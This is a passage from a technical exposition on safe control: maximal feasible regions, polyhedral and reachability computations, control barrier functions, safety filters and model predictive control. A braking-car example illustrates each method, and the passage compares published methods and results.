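Sometimes the iterates do not even converge to $S^*$. Suppose that in the starting state the controller picks any whole number $N \ge 1$. The system then moves to $N$ and counts down by one at each step, and reaching zero violates the constraint. By picking a number larger than $k$, the controller can survive $k$ steps, so the starting state belongs to every $C_k$. But whatever number it picks, the countdown ends. The states that survive every pass therefore include the starting state, although $S^*$ is empty. (Applying one further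 pass to this limit would delete the starting state, but infinitely many passes come before it.)

The limit of the recursion can also be larger than $S^*$ when the controls are bounded but the dynamics are discontinuous. Bertsekas constructed a one-dimensional example with controls between −2 and 2. Its $S^*$ consists of the points −6 and 6, while the limit also contains −5, 5 and an interval around zero. If the constraint excludes −6 and 6, $S^*$ is empty, but the recursion never removes the other points.

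He ruled such cases out with a compactness condition. For each pass, consider the pairs $(x, u)$ in which $x$ remained after the previous pass and $u$ keeps the next state in the set that remained. If these sets of pairs are nonempty and compact from some pass onwards, then $S^*$ is nonempty and compact and equals the intersection of all the $C_k$. Any open set containing $S^*$ then also contains all the iterates from some pass onwards.

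If some states survive, the condition on the pairs holds when the constraint set and a fixed set of actions are compact (closed and bounded, in Euclidean space), the next state depends continuously on the state and the action, and any disturbance is added to the next state. In the countdown, the first action needed to survive $k$ steps grows without bound as $k$ increases, so no single action works for every $k$. With a compact set of actions, the actions that work for longer and longer horizons have a limit point, and continuity ensures that this action works for every horizon.

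Under these conditions, if $S^*$ is empty, then some $C_k$ is empty, so finitely many passes are enough to show that no state is safe. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, because the car's constraint set is unbounded and its iterates still converge to $S^*$. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, so a computation that has to stop early needs an inner set or an error bound from another source.

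### Polyhedra and the cost of projection

To run the recursion, a program must store the sets and compute $\operatorname{Pre}$. It can do both exactly for a linear system $x' = Ax + Bu$ when finitely many linear inequalities describe the constraints on $x$ and $u$. The set of states that satisfy such inequalities is a polyhedron, or a polytope if it is bounded, and for such a system every $C_k$ is a polyhedron. The car is one example, with $v \ge 0$ as an extra constraint. Each pass adds one inequality, and these inequalities form the straight pieces of $D(v)$.

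If $C$ consists of the states with $Hx \le g$, then $\operatorname{Pre}(C)$ contains each $x$ for which some allowed $u$ satisfies

$$H(Ax + Bu) \le g.$$

These inequalities describe a polyhedron in the combined space of states and actions. The program must project it onto the states, which means replacing the inequalities with ones that do not contain $u$. In the interval example with $C = [-c, c]$, the lower bounds on $u$ are $-c - 2x$ and $-1$, and the upper bounds are $c - 2x$ and $1$. A suitable $u$ exists exactly when every lower bound is at most every upper bound. Two of the four resulting inequalities always hold, and the other two give $|x| \le (c+1)/2$.

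This procedure, Fourier–Motzkin elimination, works for any number of inequalities, but the number of pairs grows fast. With 20 lower and 20 upper bounds on one control variable, it produces 400 inequalities. If these split evenly into lower and upper bounds on a second variable, eliminating it gives 40,000. Many are redundant, and solving a linear program (minimising a linear function under linear inequalities) for each one shows whether it can be removed. The remaining inequalities go into the next pass, which has its own projection.

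One can also compute $\operatorname{Pre}(C)$ by adding every vector in $C$ to every possible value of $-Bu$, an operation called the Minkowski sum, and taking the states that $A$ maps into the result, but this does not avoid the difficulty. *Polyhedral control design* (Houska, Müller and Villanueva, 2025), a survey of such methods, reports that listing the facets of a Minkowski sum of polytopes is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm does it in polynomial time. Storing the corners instead of the inequalities can take more memory, since a box in 20 dimensions has 40 facets but more than a million corners.

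Listing a polytope's vertices can be much easier on average than in the worst case. For randomly generated polytopes, Houska and colleagues cite algorithms whose average running time grows with the square of the number of facets. They also describe formats that store a set as the image of a higher-dimensional polyhedron without computing the projection. Computing a Minkowski sum or an intersection then only requires stacking matrices. But the number of stored variables and inequalities keeps growing, and it remains hard to check whether one such set contains another. The outer recursion needs this check to determine when to stop.

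Fiacchini and Alamir avoid most of this computation by not seeking the largest set. They choose a simple polytope $\Omega$, such as a box around the origin, and check whether a controller can bring every state in $\Omega$ back into $\Omega$ in exactly $N$ steps. $\Omega$ need not be control invariant, and the state may leave it during those steps. Let $\Omega_k$ be the set of states that the controller can bring into $\Omega$ in $k$ steps. If the check succeeds, the convex hull of $\Omega_1, \dots, \Omega_N$ (the smallest convex set containing all of them) is control invariant. From each state in $\Omega_k$, some action leads to $\Omega_{k-1}$, or to $\Omega$ when $k = 1$, and $\Omega$ lies inside $\Omega_N$. For a weighted average of such states, the same weighted average of their actions keeps the next state in the hull, because the system is linear and the set of actions is convex.

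In the interval example, take $\Omega = [-0.5, 0.5]$. The states that can reach $\Omega$ in one step form $[-0.75, 0.75]$, which contains $\Omega$ and is control invariant. With $\Omega = [-2, 2]$, the test fails for every $N$, so the method has to shrink the starting set first.

They showed how to check the return condition with a single linear program, without computing the Minkowski sum. The test is sufficient but not necessary, so it may reject a set that meets the condition. The basic method ignores the constraints on the state. The simplest remedy is to shrink the resulting set until it fits inside them, which preserves control invariance because the system is linear and the convex set of actions contains zero. For a system with 20 states and 10 inputs, they computed an approximation of $S^*$ with $N = 15$ in less than two seconds. This result is for a known linear system without disturbances,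 and the computed control-invariant set may leave out some safe states.

Linear programming can also account for disturbances. In *Optimized Robust Control Invariant Sets for Constrained Linear Discrete-Time Systems*, Raković, Mayne and colleagues (2005) compute a robust control-invariant set, in which every state has an action that keeps the next state in the set for every disturbance from a given bounded set. They write each state as the sum of the effects of the last $k$ disturbances and plan the controller's response to each disturbance so that the disturbance has no effect after $k$ steps. A single linear program finds these responses, which determine both the set and its controller.

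In their two-dimensional example, the control may not exceed 2.4 in magnitude. The first two linear controllers they tried gave invariant sets that extended outside the constraint set and required controls of up to 2.468 and 3. The linear program with $k = 5$ found sets that fit inside it and required controls of at most 1.975. These sets may be much smaller than $S^*$, however, because the program minimizes how much of the allowed states and controls they use. This suits an engineer who wants to hold a system near a target, but a learner that has to explore needs a larger set.

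Fixing the shape of the set in advance reduces the computation further. Bertsekas iterated a matrix equation to compute ellipsoids in which a linear controller can keep a disturbed linear system. Such ellipsoids exist if a linear controller can stabilise the system and the control limits are wide enough. An ellipsoid centred at the origin in 20 dimensions takes only 210 numbers to store, but the largest one that fits inside a box fills only about one part in 40 million of it. In two dimensions, the largest ellipse inside a rectangle fills 79% of it.

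### The same recursion on a function

For nonlinear systems, the sets $C_k$ may have no convenient description in terms of inequalities. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability instead computes a function on the state space and reads the set off from its sign. The reachability function of a policy, in the notation of Yang and colleagues, is

$$F^\pi(x) = \max_t\, h(x_t),$$

the worst value of the constraint function along the trajectory that starts at $x$. It is at or below zero exactly when the policy satisfies the constraint at every step. With the best possible actions, the function becomes $F^*$, which satisfies

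$$F^*(x) = \max\{h(x),\; \min_u F^*(x')\}.$$

The worst value from $x$ onwards is the larger of the value at $x$ and the worst value from the next state onwards, which the controller minimizes by its choice of action. In continuous time, the corresponding equation is a partial differential equation of Hamilton–Jacobi type, which gives the method its name.

To solve the equation, start with $F_0 = h$ and repeatedly insert the latest function on the right-hand side:

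$$F_{k+1}(x) = \max\{h(x),\; \min_u F_k(x')\}.$$

The value $F_{k+1}(x)$ is at most zero exactly when $x$ satisfies the constraint and some action leads to a state where $F_k$ is at most zero. This is also the condition for $x$ to be in $C_{k+1}$, so at each pass $k$ of the two computations, $C_k$ is the set of states where $F_k \le 0$.

The car is closest to the obstacle, or furthest past it, when it stops. With $h = -d$ and full braking, this gives

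$$F^*(d, v) = D(v) - d.$$

When the car is 15 m from the obstacle and moving at 20 m/s, the value is 6, because the car ends up 6 m past the obstacle. At 7 m and 10 m/s, the value is −1.5, because the car stops with 1.5 m to spare. The value for the first state starts at −15, reaches −0.6 after nine passes and 0.5 after ten, and settles at 6 after twenty. It changes sign on the tenth pass, the same pass in which the set recursion deletes the state. Unlike a list of safe states, the value function also gives the margin by which a state is safe or unsafe.

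The equation has other solutions besides $F^*$. If $h$ never exceeds 100, the constant function 100 is also a solution, and it marks every state as unsafe. Such errors are conservative, because for any solution $F$, taking the minimising action never increases $F$, and $h$ never exceeds $F$, so a state with $F \le 0$ is safe. The iteration from $F_0 = h$ avoids the larger solutions because it approaches $F^*$ from below. For the same reason, stopping it early can leave negative values at states where a violation is unavoidable, just as stopping the set iteration early can leave such states in the set. Practical solvers often add a discount factor, which makes the solution unique and lets the iteration converge from any starting function. This matters for the learned versions in a later section.

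### Grids in many dimensions

A computer can store $F_k$ as a table of values on a grid. With 100 points per axis, the car's two state variables give $100^2 = 10^4$ cells. A system with six state variables, such as the position and velocity of a drone in three dimensions, needs $10^{12}$ cells. At 8 bytes per value, the first table takes 80 kilobytes and the second takes 8 terabytes. Each pass also has to try several actions in every cell. Halving the grid spacing multiplies the number of cells by 4 in two dimensions and by 64 in six.

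A grid also introduces errors, because the next state usually falls between grid points. Suppose the grid for the car has a spacing of 1 m and 1 m/s, and the solver rounds each next state to the nearest point. A car at 4 m/s with no distance left moves 0.4 m past the obstacle, but the solver rounds its distance back to zero. The same happens at 3, 2 and 1 m/s, so the solver classifies the car as safe even though it needs 1 m to stop. Rounding every distance down would make the errors conservative for this system. For other systems, the safe direction may be less clear. The iteration on a finite grid always ends, but its result is guaranteed to hold for the real system only if the solver controls these errors.

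Neural networks can represent $F^*$ without a grid. Yang and colleagues consider this a promising way to avoid the poor scaling of Hamilton-Jacobi methods, but note that such approaches often lack formal guarantees. A network may assign a negative value to a doomed state because of imperfect training, limited data or finite capacity. Combining reachability with formal verification of the network is meant to restore the guarantee, but these methods often scale poorly too, which Yang and colleagues call an open problem.

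## Barrier functions and safety indices

An engineer can use a control barrier function instead of computing $F^*$ over the whole state space. The engineer proposes a function $B$ of the state, perhaps from the physics of the problem, and checks a one-step inequality. If the inequality holds, the states with $B(x) \le 0$ form a control-invariant set, and a controller can keep the system in that set by looking only one step ahead.

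### The barrier condition

A function $B$ is a discrete-time control barrier function if it has two properties:

1. $B(x) > 0$ at every state where the constraint fails, that is, where $h(x) > 0$.
2. From every state with $B(x) \le 0$, some available action leads to a state $x'$ with

$$B(x') \le (1-\alpha)B(x),$$

where $\alpha$ is a constant with $0 < \alpha \le 1$.

If $B(x) \le 0$, then $(1-\alpha)B(x) \le 0$, so the action in the second property gives $B(x') \le 0$. The set $\{x : B(x) \le 0\}$ is therefore control invariant. By the first property, it also lies inside the constraint set, so it is a feasible region.

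The inequality lets the margin $-B(x)$ shrink by at most a fraction $\alpha$ per step. With $\alpha = 1$ it only requires the next state to stay in the set, and as $\alpha$ approaches 0 it hardly lets the margin shrink. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) adjusts $\alpha$ to move between a permissive invariance check and a filter that intervenes early. Many papers replace the constant with an increasing function of $B$.

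Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace barrier functions back to Nagumo's condition on the boundary. Some early versions for systems with a controller did not let $B$ increase anywhere in the set. That makes every smaller set $B(x) \le -c$ invariant too, so a car with ten metres of margin could never use any of it. The modern condition lets $B$ increase in the interior but not on the boundary. In continuous time, a converse also holds. If a controller keeps the system in a compact set $B(x) \le 0$, and $B$ is smooth with a nonzero gradient on the boundary, then $B$ satisfies the barrier condition on that set for some increasing function in place of $\alpha$. The condition therefore excludes none of these sets, and the hard part is finding $B$.

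Yang and colleagues require the second property at every state, including those outside the set, so that a system that has left the set moves back towards it. The car cannot satisfy this requirement, because a car that has stopped past the obstacle stays there and $B$ cannot fall. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) imposes the condition only inside the set. They point out that attraction from outside means little when the set is maximal, since no policy can guarantee safety from there.

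### The safety filter

A safety filter sits between a policy and the system. The policy proposes an action $u_{\text{prop}}$, and the filter applies the solution of

$$\min_{u \in U(x)} \|u - u_{\text{prop}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad B(f(x,u)) \le (1-\alpha)B(x).$$

If the proposed action satisfies the inequality, the filter passes it on unchanged. Otherwise, the filter replaces it with the nearest action that satisfies it. The guarantee holds whatever the policy proposes, so the policy can be a human driver or a partly trained neural network. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds a filter of this kind around a learning policy.

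In continuous time, if the velocity depends linearly on the action, the constraint is a single linear inequality in $u$. The filter is then a quadratic program, which computers solve quickly, and Ames and colleagues give an explicit formula for the solution when there are no action limits. For discrete time, *Computing Safe Control Inputs using Discrete-Time Matrix Control Barrier Functions* (2025) points out that the constraint is convex only if $B$ is convex (in the sign convention used here), and that a nonconvex constraint can make the filter too slow to run in real time. The car's barrier meets this condition because $D(v)$ is convex.

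The filter also minimises only the current correction. *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) points out that this does not account for how the current action affects later corrections. A slightly larger correction now might avoid several large ones later.

### A published barrier that fails on the car

For the braking car, Yang and colleagues propose the barrier

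$$B(d, v) = -d + 0.05v^2$$

with $\alpha = 0.1$. Its set is $d \ge v^2/20$, which failed the one-step check earlier because even full braking raises $B$ by 0.05 per step from any speed of at least 1 m/s. The rate condition fails well before the edge of the set. At these speeds it requires $B + 0.05 \le 0.9B$, which holds only when $B \le -0.5$.

The filter fails in some safe states. At 5 m/s and 1.6 m from the obstacle, the car needs 1.5 m to stop, so full braking prevents a collision. But $B$ is −0.35, the inequality requires a next value of at most −0.315, and full braking reaches only −0.30. The filter therefore has no solution, and an engineer would have to decide separately what the car should do.

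Yang and colleagues acknowledge that $\alpha$ cannot be chosen freely when actions are bounded, and say they chose its value empirically without verifying the second property. The same set satisfied Nagumo's condition in continuous time, so the problem comes from applying the candidate in discrete time steps, which is how almost everyone runs these filters. *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations of Continuous-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2024) notes that real controllers process states and commands only at discrete times, and that solving the quadratic program and communicating the result add delays.

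A larger coefficient does not fully fix the problem. For any $k$, the set $d \ge kv^2$ includes states where a slow car has $d < 0.1v$ and hits the obstacle in the next step. With $k = 0.5$, another value that Yang and colleagues try, these cars overshoot by at most 5 mm. The error hardly matters in practice, but the set is still not control invariant.

The exact stopping distance repairs the barrier:

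$$B(d, v) = D(v) - d.$$

$B$ is positive whenever $d < 0$, because $D(v)$ is never negative. Full braking keeps $B$ constant, so if $B \le 0$, its next value is also $B$, which is at most $(1-\alpha)B$ for every $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. $B$ therefore has both properties, and the set where $B \le 0$ is the whole maximal feasible region.

This $B$ is the reachability function $F^*$ of the car, and the repair works in general. The equation for $F^*$ implies that the best action never increases $F^*$, so wherever $F^* \le 0$ that action satisfies the barrier inequality. Oh and colleagues prove this for systems with bounded disturbances, using a function that accounts for the worst disturbance.

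### What the rate limit costs

When the car is at 7 m and moving at 10 m/s, the repaired barrier has the value −1.5. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the next value must be at most −1.35. The next distance is 6 m, so the next stopping distance can be at most 4.65 m, which limits the speed to 9.15 m/s. The car therefore has to brake at 8.5 m/s² or more. It could stay in the set without braking, because after coasting for one step it would have 6 m left and need 5.5 m to stop.

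| $\alpha$ | Highest next value of $B$ | Least braking at 7 m and 10 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1.35 | 8.5 m/s² |
| 0.3 | −1.05 | 5.5 m/s² |
| 0.5 | −0.75 | 2.5 m/s² |
| 1 | 0 | none |

At 10 m/s, a filter with $\alpha = 0.1$ forbids coasting when the car is closer than 15.5 m, while a filter with $\alpha = 1$ forbids it only when the car is closer than 6.5 m. Both filters protect the same set, but the first rules out many safe actions.

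In return, the filter intervenes gradually. With $\alpha = 1$, the car may coast until almost the last moment and then has to brake nearly as hard as it can, so a small error in the model or in $B$ can cause a crash. Oh and colleagues compared gradual and last-minute intervention on a simulated four-legged robot with a 36-dimensional state, while an adversary pushed it with forces of up to 50 newtons. The robot stayed safe in 16% of runs without a filter and in 38% with a filter that switched to a fallback policy only when the proposed action would take the robot out of the learned set. Their barrier filter kept the robot safe in all 50 trials and changed its commands less. They attribute the switching filter's poor result to errors in the learned function, which last-minute intervention amplifies. This is plausible, but the filters also chose corrective actions differently, so the comparison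 does not isolate the effect of the rate limit.

### Constraints that the action reaches late

The simplest candidate is the constraint function itself, $B = h = -d$. It fails because the next distance, $d - 0.1v$, does not depend on the action. The inequality becomes $0.1v \le \alpha d$, and the controller cannot change whether it holds in the current state.

The relative degree of a constraint is the number of times one must differentiate $h$ before the action appears. The first derivative of the distance contains only the speed and the second contains the acceleration, so the car's constraint has relative degree two.

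A high-order barrier deals with this by turning the inequality that the action cannot influence into a new constraint. For the car, define

$$\psi(x) = h(x') - (1-\alpha_1)h(x) = 0.1v - \alpha_1 d.$$

As long as $\psi \le 0$, the distance shrinks by at most a fraction $\alpha_1$ per step and never becomes negative. The action affects the next value of $\psi$, so the filter can enforce a second inequality, $\psi(x') \le (1-\alpha_2)\psi(x)$. Constraints of higher relative degree need longer chains of inequalities. When a system's constraints have different relative degrees, each needs its own chain, which makes the filter and its invariant set hard to design, as *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (2025) explains.

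This construction would work for any $\alpha_1$ between 0 and 1 if braking were unlimited, but it may fail with real brakes. On the boundary $\psi = 0$, staying in the set requires braking of at least $10\alpha_1 v$. With $\alpha_1 = 0.1$ and a speed of 20 m/s, that is 20 m/s², twice what the car can do. For the set to be valid at speeds up to 20 m/s, $\alpha_1$ can be at most 0.05. At that value the set is $d \ge 2v$, a two-second gap. This requires 40 m at 20 m/s, where 21 m would be enough, and 20 m at 10 m/s, where 5.5 m would be enough.

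The safety index, which Changliu Liu and Masayoshi Tomizuka proposed in 2014, builds the derivatives in from the start:

$$\phi = h + k_1\dot{h} + \dots + k_n h^{(n)}.$$

The coefficients must make all roots of $1 + k_1 s + \dots + k_n s^n$ negative real numbers, and the action must affect the first derivative of $h^{(n)}$. For the car, $\phi = -d + kv$, so $k = 2$ gives the two-second gap again. A designer may replace $h$ in the sum with another function that is non-positive on the same states, which changes the shape of the set's boundary.

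In discrete time, the filter requires $\phi(x') \le \max\{\phi(x) - \eta,\, 0\}$. Inside the set $\phi \le 0$, this only requires the system to stay there, as a barrier with $\alpha = 1$ does. Outside the set, $\phi$ must fall by at least $\eta$ per step until it reaches zero. If $\eta > 0$ and the required actions exist, the system therefore returns to the set in finite time.

*Safe Adaptation with Multiplicative Uncertainties Using Robust Safe Set Algorithm* (2019) shows that without action limits, some action can always decrease $\phi$ as fast as necessary. With limits, the designer has to choose the coefficients so that wherever $\phi = 0$, some available action can stop $\phi$ from rising. *Safety Index Synthesis via Sum-of-Squares Programming* (2022) turns this choice into an optimisation problem over polynomials, and *Safety Index Synthesis with State-dependent Control Space* (2023)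 extends the approach to action limits that vary with the state.

For collision avoidance Yang and colleagues use a ready-made rule from earlier work. Applied to the linear index, it requires $k$ to be at least a tenth of the top speed, which is 2 for a top speed of 20 m/s. They also test a curved index,

$$\phi = 0.12 - \sqrt{d} + 0.23v,$$

which satisfies the rule at every speed. It requires 22.3 m at 20 m/s, close to the exact 21 m, and the whole set lies inside the maximal feasible region. In the stepped model, full braking keeps the car in the set at any speed above about 0.85 m/s. A slower car on the edge may leave the set in one step, but it then stands still, in the worst case about 5 mm short of the obstacle. The constant 0.12, which Yang and colleagues added to absorb numerical errors, prevents the collision. Their quadratic barrier has no such allowance.

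Tests may not expose an invalid candidate barrier function. Oh and colleagues took a hand-made barrier function for an inverted pendulum from earlier work that assumed unlimited control. They then limited the control, which makes the barrier function invalid. All 20 of their simulated runs stayed safe, even though the runs started near the edge of the barrier function's set and the disturbances were computed to defeat the particular safety filter that used it.

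### How much a barrier certifies, and at what price

Critics usually object that barriers protect only part of the maximal feasible region. *Safety with Agency* (2025), which studies filters for assisted race driving, describes this as a trade-off for smooth intervention. Yun and colleagues add that constructing and verifying explicit barriers and safety indices scales poorly with the number of state variables and often leads to overly cautious behaviour. The two-second gap is an example of such caution, since a learner required to keep it would never discover that it can approach the obstacle faster.

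The converse theorem and the repaired car barrier show that the loss comes from the choice of $B$. Using $F^*$ as the barrier removes the loss but requires computing $F^*$. Oh et al. learned an approximation for the pendulum, and the resulting set nearly matched the maximal one, which they could compute on a grid because the pendulum has only two state variables. They had no maximal set to compare against for the 36-dimensional robot.

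Other methods search for a good barrier directly. Sum-of-squares programming finds polynomial barriers and proves that they are valid, but it generally needs polynomial dynamics. *ReLU Barrier Functions for Nonlinear Systems with Constrained Control* (2026) combines control-invariant sets obtained with different values of $\alpha$, since their union is also control invariant. The resulting set is larger than those from sum-of-squares programming and an earlier neural method.

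Checking a candidate, however it was obtained, is much easier than computing the maximal region, because the check involves one inequality per state and no iteration. The check must still cover infinitely many states. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) divides the state space into simplices (triangles and their higher-dimensional counterparts). On each simplex, the method computes linear upper and lower bounds on the network, its gradient and the dynamics. If these bounds don't show whether the inequality holds, the method splits the simplex along its longest edge and repeats the check on each part.

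Vertovec and colleagues verified all six of their test networks on an old consumer graphics card. Five took between 1.7 seconds and two and a half minutes, and the sixth took 36 minutes and about three million pieces. A general-purpose solver needed over ten minutes for the network that the new method checked in 1.7 seconds, and it ran out of time on two others. The benchmark systems are small, however, and they describe finding the barrier with the largest invariant set as an open challenge.

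Methods for enforcing barriers are further along than methods for synthesizing them. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) flew a barrier-based filter on a modified F-16 fighter jet, in fourteen scenarios over five flights. The filter enforced limits on acceleration, altitude and position while a pilot flew the aircraft, sometimes deliberately trying to break them, and every limit held. Like Yun and colleagues, they started from a small known set and a backup manoeuvre rather than an explicit barrier, and simulated the manoeuvre to check whether the aircraft could still get back. They also dropped the quadratic program, because it needs gradients of the simulated trajectory, which take a lot of computation for an aircraft model. Their filter mixes the pilot's command with the backup command and gives the backup more weight as the aircraft nears the edge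 of the set.

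## Feasible states, feasible policies and feasible optimisation problems

A safety filter checks one step ahead and relies on a barrier function to keep later steps safe, whereas model predictive control (MPC) plans several steps ahead. At every step, the controller uses a model to find the best sequence of actions over a fixed number of future steps (the horizon), applies only the first action, and plans again from the state it has reached. Because the plan doesn't account for what happens after the horizon, the controller can steer the system into a state from which no plan satisfies the constraints.

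### When the horizon is too short

Let $x_{i|t}$ be the state that the controller predicts at time $t$ for $i$ steps later, so $x_{0|t}$ is the current state. The simplest way to include safety is to require $h(x_{i|t}) \le 0$ for $i = 0, 1, \dots, n$, which Yang and colleagues call a pointwise constraint.

When the car is at 15 m and 20 m/s, this planning problem has a solution for $n = 9$, because the plan ends before the collision. It has none for $n = 10$, because even full braking takes the car past the obstacle at the tenth step. In general, the problem has a solution exactly when the state is in $C_n$, the set that remains after $n$ passes of the outer recursion. Using a short horizon or stopping the recursion early therefore leaves in states from which a later constraint violation is unavoidable, because both cover only the first $n$ steps.

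A controller with a short horizon can also move the system from a safe state to one where it can no longer avoid violating the constraint. Suppose the car is at 22 m and 20 m/s, where full braking would stop it with a metre to spare, and the controller minimises the sum of $a^2$ with $n = 10$. Coasting covers 20 m in ten steps, so a plan without any braking satisfies the constraint and gives a sum of zero. The controller coasts for one step, which brings the car to 20 m, but the car needs 21 m to stop.

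At 20 m/s, the controller coasts while at least 20 m remain, so it always brakes too late to stop the car. The car crashes from every starting distance even though the controller solves each planning problem perfectly. A better solver would not help, because the fault is in how the planning problem is formulated.

For the car, a longer horizon fixes the problem. *Receding-Constraint Model Predictive Control using a Learned Approximate Control-Invariant Set* (2023) notes that a sufficiently long horizon keeps the problem solvable, but that the necessary length is generally unknown. For some systems, no single horizon rules out every doomed state. In the earlier system $x' = 2x + u$ with $|u| \le 1$, only the states from −1 to 1 are safe, but the planning problem with $n = 10$ has a solution at $x = 1.008$. With $n = 11$, it has no solution at $x = 1.008$ but still has one at $x = 1.004$.

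### Ending the plan in an invariant set

An MPC problem is recursively feasible if, whenever it has a solution now, it also has one at every later step. *Implementation of Linear Model Predictive Control* (2021), a tutorial, obtains this property in the usual way, by making each plan end in a control-invariant set. Call this terminal set $X_f$, and let it lie inside the constraint set. With a horizon of $N$ steps, the controller looks for available actions $u_{0|t}, \dots, u_{N-1|t}$ such that

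$$h(x_{i|t}) \le 0 \;\text{ for } i = 0, \dots, N-1, \qquad x_{N|t} \in X_f.$$

Suppose it finds such a plan and applies the first action. If the model is exact, the system moves to $x_{1|t}$. A new plan from there is easy to construct:

1. Drop the action that the controller has just applied and keep $u_{1|t}, \dots, u_{N-1|t}$. These actions lead through the same states as before and end at $x_{N|t}$.
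2. Since $x_{N|t}$ is in $X_f$, some available action keeps the next state in $X_f$. Append that action.

The new plan again has $N$ actions. The states up to $x_{N-1|t}$ satisfied the constraint in the old plan, $x_{N|t}$ satisfies it because $X_f$ lies inside the constraint set, and the final state is in $X_f$. So the planning problem at time $t+1$ has a solution. The same argument applies at every later time step.

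The proof needs the shifted plan only to exist, so the controller does not have to follow it. The proof also does not assume that the old plan was optimal, so a solver that runs out of time may return any plan that meets the constraints. If it returns nothing, the controller can use the shifted plan.

The same construction works for different controllers. *SDC-Based Model Predictive Control* (2025) uses it for quadrotors, appending the action of a linear controller designed around a resting state to the shifted plan. *A Unified Framework for Robust Data-Driven Model Predictive Control with Terminal Ingredients* (2026) applies the construction to a controller that predicts from recorded inputs and outputs. Its proof must also construct the weights that combine the recorded data into the shifted plan, and a slack term for the remaining mismatch.

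Recursive feasibility does not imply that the system reaches its target. For convergence, *Parallel Explicit Model Predictive Control* (2019) adds an assumption about the cost assigned to the end of the plan. The proof above also requires an exact model, since a disturbance could move the system to a state other than $x_{1|t}$, where the shifted plan may fail.

With a terminal set, the problem has a solution from exactly the states in $I_N$, the set that the inner method produces after $N$ passes from $I_0 = X_f$. The next table gives the smallest distance at which the problem has a solution for a car at 20 m/s. The two-second gap is the set $d \ge 2v$, which is control invariant at speeds up to 20 m/s.

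| Required end of the plan | $N = 5$ | $N = 10$ | $N = 15$ | $N = 20$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any state with $d \ge 0$ | 9 m | 15.5 m | 19.5 m | 21 m |
| Two-second gap | 39 m | 35.5 m | 29.5 m | 21 m |
| Stopped car with $d \ge 0$ | no solution | no solution | no solution | 21 m |
| $S^*$ | 21 m | 21 m | 21 m | 21 m |

Without a terminal set, the problems with short horizons have solutions even for some cars that cannot stop. The three terminal sets exclude all such cars, but a small terminal set also excludes many safe ones unless the plan is long. Requiring the plan to end at rest avoids computing an invariant set, but *Receding-Constraint Model Predictive Control using a Learned Approximate Control-Invariant Set* notes that this may drastically reduce the set of states from which the controller works. With $S^*$ as the terminal set, the horizon does not affect which states have a solution.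 It can still affect how well the controller performs, because a longer plan accounts for more of the future cost.

The terminal set $S^*$ also corrects the controller that coasted at 22 m. A plan that ends in $S^*$ must stay in $S^*$ throughout, so the car has to brake at 5 m/s² or more in the first step.

### The real constraint and the imposed constraint

MPC and RL both solve a planning problem and apply the solution to the real system. MPC solves it again at every step, whereas RL usually solves it before deployment, by working through a long series of imperfect policies. Yang and colleagues argue that existing feasibility theory for MPC does not cover these intermediate policies. A problem can be recursively feasible under its optimal policy while an intermediate policy drives the system into a state from which the problem has no solution.

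Their theory separates the constraint of the task from the constraint in the planning problem. The real constraint is $h(x_t) \le 0$ at every future step, and the designer cannot change it. The designer does choose the imposed constraint,

$$g(x_{i|t}) \le 0 \;\text{ for } i = 0, 1, \dots, n,$$

where $n$ may be infinite. (Yang and colleagues call the two the real-time and the virtual-time constraint.) The imposed constraint may take a different form from the real one and may vary along the plan. It only has to be at least as strict as the real constraint at the current state. Pointwise constraints, terminal sets and barrier conditions are all imposed constraints in this sense.

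The theory defines four regions for any imposed constraint and policy $\pi$. The last column applies the definitions to the car at 20 m/s, with the pointwise constraint $n = 10$ and the policy that always brakes at 5 m/s².

| Region | Condition for a state $x$ to belong to it | Distance at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Initially feasible region, $X_{\text{init}}$ | Some policy satisfies the imposed constraint from $x$ | 15.5 m or more |
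| Initially feasible region of a policy, $X_{\text{init}}(\pi)$ | $\pi$ satisfies the imposed constraint from $x$ | 17.75 m or more |
| Endlessly feasible region, $X_{\text{edls}}$ | $x$ is in $X_{\text{init}}$, and the state stays there forever if the controller follows, at each step, any policy that satisfies the imposed constraint | none |
| Endlessly feasible region of a policy, $X_{\text{edls}}(\pi)$ | $\pi$ satisfies the imposed constraint from $x$ and from every later state that it reaches | 41 m or more |

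Under the gentle policy, the car travels 17.75 m in ten steps, so from 18 m away it satisfies the imposed ten-step constraint at first but hits the obstacle soon afterwards. No starting distance puts the car in $X_{\text{edls}}$, because the constraint allows it to coast until it is too close to stop.

### How the regions fit inside one another

Yang and colleagues prove four containments. The constraint set is $C_0$, as before, and the first three hold for every policy and every imposed constraint:

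1. $X_{\text{edls}} \subseteq X_{\text{init}} \subseteq C_0$.
2. $X_{\text{edls}}(\pi) \subseteq X_{\text{init}}(\pi) \subseteq X_{\text{init}}$.
3. $X_{\text{edls}}(\pi) \subseteq S^*$.
4. If $X_{\text{init}}(\pi) = X_{\text{init}}$, then $X_{\text{edls}} \subseteq X_{\text{edls}}(\pi)$.

The third containment holds because a policy that is endlessly feasible at a state satisfies the real constraint at every step from that state onward. Therefore, no choice of $g$ lets a planner make a state outside $S^*$ safe.

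The condition in the fourth containment is necessary. When the car is 4.5 m from the obstacle and moving at 9 m/s, full braking stops it exactly at the obstacle, and the ten-step constraint permits nothing gentler. Every permitted policy therefore keeps the car safe, and the state is in $X_{\text{edls}}$. A policy that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 8.55 m to stop, so it crashes. The constraint does not permit that policy at this state, so a guarantee about permitted policies does not cover it.

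An optimal policy $\pi^*$ does meet the condition, since it solves the planning problem wherever a solution exists. (For MPC, $\pi^*$ stands for the plan that the controller computes at each step.) Combining the containments gives

$$X_{\text{edls}} \subseteq X_{\text{edls}}(\pi^*) \subseteq S^*.$$

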